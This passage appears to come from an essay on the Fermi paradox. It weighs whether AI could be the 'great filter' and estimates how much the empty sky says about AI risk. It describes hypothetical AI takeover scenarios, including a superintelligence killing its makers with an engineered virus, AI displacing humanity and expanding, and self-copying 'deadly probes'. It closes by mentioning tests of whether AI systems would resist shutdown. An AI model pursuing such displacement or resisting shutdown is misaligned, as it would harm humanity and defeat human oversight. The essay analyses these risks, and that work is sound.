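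These requirements apply only to a late filter that explains most of the silence by itself. Smaller risks could lie ahead, but the silence is almost useless for detecting them. In the published three-step results, each order of magnitude between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻²⁴ holds about 2 per cent of the probability. If 99 in 100 civilisations fail after our stage, the past steps could be a hundred times easier and we should still expect to see no one, but this raises *p* only from 0.70 to about 0.74. Someone who gave this failure rate a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expected nearly every civilisation to succeed, should raise that estimate to about 10.5 per cent.

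### Dying out, staying home or going unseen

A closed future could mean that civilisations die out, stay home or spread in ways that astronomers can't see. All three would leave the sky looking equally empty, so the lack of visible civilisations raises their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose someone initially gives a closed future a 1 per cent chance, made up of 0.2 per cent for extinction, 0.5 for staying home and 0.3 for expanding unseen. If the past was almost certainly easy, these become about 10, 25 and 15 per cent. The chance of a closed future is then about 50 per cent, but the chance of extinction is only about 10 per cent.

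Wilman and colleagues describe one reason civilisations might stay home. If human energy use kept growing by 2.6 per cent a year, the waste heat alone would start to warm the planet by about 2250. A civilisation that wanted to last might therefore learn to keep its population and energy use steady. Another proposal is that civilisations trying to grow exponentially across the galaxy use up what they depend on and collapse before anyone can detect them.

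Both ideas might describe most civilisations, but neither easily describes all of them. Hanson thinks a civilisation could prevent expansion indefinitely only by controlling reproduction, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas. Otherwise, a small group that wanted to leave eventually could. A physical limit on travel between stars would be a more reliable barrier because it would stop everyone.

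### AI as the filter

AI meets some of the requirements for a late filter. Many kinds of civilisation might invent it, perhaps within a few centuries of inventing radio. But unlike most other dangers, AI could spread through space after its makers were gone. The table shows what distant astronomers would see in each case.

| What happens | What astronomers would see |
|---|---|
| AI helps its makers expand | A visible expansion |
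| AI destroys or displaces its makers, then expands | A visible expansion |
| AI destroys its makers, then shuts down or stays home | No expansion |
| A war kills the makers and wrecks their machines | No expansion |
| AI spreads using very little energy | Little or nothing |

From a distance, a civilization spreading through the galaxy would look much the same as an AI that had displaced its makers and then expanded. Nobody has seen either, and both absences would be explained if the steps leading to intelligent life were very unlikely. The silence is therefore little evidence for or against the danger that AI will displace humanity and then expand.

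In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that AI could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, because it develops much faster than spaceflight. Better AI mostly needs data and computing power, while settling other planets also takes large amounts of energy, new materials and ways to stay healthy in space. A civilisation would therefore probably build an AI far more capable than itself while it still lived on one planet, where a single disaster could destroy it.

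Garrett describes two such disasters. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons, and its fast decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus, because it decided that they used too much energy and space. Garrett concludes that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they begin to communicate by radio. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years, so only one or two would exist at any time.

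This could explain why radio astronomers hear nothing, but it is much harder to explain why no civilisation has spread through the galaxy. At one new civilisation every hundred years, about 100 million would have arisen in the galaxy over ten billion years. If even one had escaped and spread, its descendants could be everywhere by now. AI would therefore have to stop practically all 100 million from spreading, not just shorten their *average* lifetime.

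For AI to be the main filter, an AI disaster would also have to stop the machines from spreading to other stars. Garrett accepts that machines would be well suited to such travel, but suggests that the disaster might destroy them along with their makers. This is plausible for a nuclear war. It is much less clear why a superintelligent AI that had deliberately killed its makers would always die out or stay at home. Wilman and colleagues agree that AI could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but call the idea that it would also threaten itself "more speculative".

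Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets, so that a disaster on one planet would not end humanity. There are good reasons to regulate AI whether or not it explains why we have found no sign of other civilizations. Settling other planets would help more against a war on Earth than against a hostile superintelligence, which might be able to follow the settlers.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, gives a different reason why there might be no machines to see. He argues that intelligent species have fewer children as they become richer and gain control over reproduction. In his model, if the average woman eventually has 1.35 children, the human population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls to 10,000 around the year 3000. In this account, the machines that replaced human workers would be tools without consciousness,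 and would stop once nobody was left to use them.

As a universal filter, this has the same weakness as the idea that everyone chooses to stay home. A group that kept having larger families would gradually make up more of the population. Dougan also infers from the silence that machines won't become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. But we would also expect silence if hardly anyone had ever built such machines. Machines also wouldn't need to be conscious to spread, since an unconscious tool designed to copy itself could do so.

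### Quiet machines

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev puts the barrier slightly later than Garrett does. The critical point comes when AI can run industry away from the home planet, using local materials to repair and extend it, and can launch probes to other stars. Until then, a civilisation is fragile and confined to a small region. Ivliev roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this point.

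After that point, expansion would take little energy. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light would require 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much sunlight as a square kilometre of space near Earth receives in nine hours. Such probes could reach stars 100 light years away in 10,000 years. They could carry records, scientific instruments and the genetic information needed to restore living things. Even a civilisation that didn't want an empire might send them as a backup in case of disaster at home.

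Ivliev is replying partly to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who argues that rational AI advisers would talk civilisations out of expansion driven by prestige or romance. Ivliev answers that the advisers might reject expansion for those reasons but would still want a backup for their civilisation. At least a few civilisations would therefore send probes, yet we have found none. Ivliev concludes that probably no old civilisation within reach of us ever got that far.

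| | Garrett | Ivliev |
|---|---|---|
| What stops civilisations | AI destroys them while they live on one planet | Most never reach self-sustaining industry in space; AI is one possible reason |
| What successful machines would do | They seem to die along with their makers | Spread slowly, using little energy |
| What the silence shows | Civilisations end within a few centuries | No old civilisation near us passed the barrier |

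Ivliev's account handles the machines better because it doesn't need every AI to destroy itself. But its two main claims are in tension. The quieter an expansion is, the less our failure to see one shows that nobody has passed the barrier. The argument must then rely on the absence of alien probes in the solar system, where hardly anyone has looked for objects weighing a few kilograms.

A second difficulty comes from Ivliev's argument that civilisations can't *all* have refused to expand, because a few with different values would be enough to break the pattern. The same reasoning suggests that they can't all have expanded quietly. If one in a thousand used energy on the scale Hanson imagined, we should expect to see them. Quiet expansion therefore plausibly describes some civilisations, but it can't remove the need for a filter.

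Machines could also be the filter. Wilman and colleagues discuss the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which self-copying machines spread through a galaxy and destroy young civilisations. Most other late filters require the same disaster to happen independently to nearly every civilisation, but with probes, a single civilisation could stop all the later ones in its galaxy. The hypothesis would explain why we detect no other civilisations, but so would an empty galaxy, and there is no direct evidence of such probes.

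AI might make a late filter less likely to stop Earth's civilisation from reaching the stars. Hanson notes that an ecological collapse could end a civilisation's chances only if it came before the civilisation could do without its biology, for example by creating machine intelligence. If AI makes it possible to leave Earth sooner, there is less time for other disasters to happen first. This might reassure someone worried only about whether anything from Earth reaches the stars, but perhaps not someone worried about humans.

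### Why evidence about AI matters more

To estimate the danger from AI, we need to know whether people can build very capable systems that reliably do what their makers want, and whether they can stop the ones that don't. Researchers can study these questions with experiments on real systems. We can't answer them from the lack of visible alien civilisations, because we would see the same thing under most of the possible answers. If the past steps were hard, there may be no other civilisation in the visible universe that has ever tried to build AI.

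Katja Grace, whose SIA argument puts much of the filter ahead of us, also led a large survey of AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers less extreme harms. In its survey of May and June 2026, experts and skilled forecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

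These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the researchers disagree widely. But the researchers can at least take into account how AI systems behave and how people are using them.

The 5 per cent is not a suitable value for *q* in the update formula. *q* is the probability that practically no civilisation in our position ever expands, whereas a 5 per cent risk for humanity could mean that 95 per cent of such civilisations come through safely. The survey question also covers futures in which AI permanently takes power from humans and then spreads through space, which do not count as closed.

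Suppose instead that someone starts with a 0.2 per cent chance that AI ruins almost every civilisation and leaves nothing that expands. This is a fifth of the initial 1 per cent for a closed future. With the published three-step weights, the silence raises it to about 0.28 per cent. With *p* at 0.16, its value before the dates are taken into account, the chance reaches only 1.2 per cent. It would rise to 10 per cent for someone almost certain that the past was easy and that we would notice an expansion. For anyone less certain, a reliable test of whether advanced AI systems would resist being shut down could change the estimate far more than the silence does.
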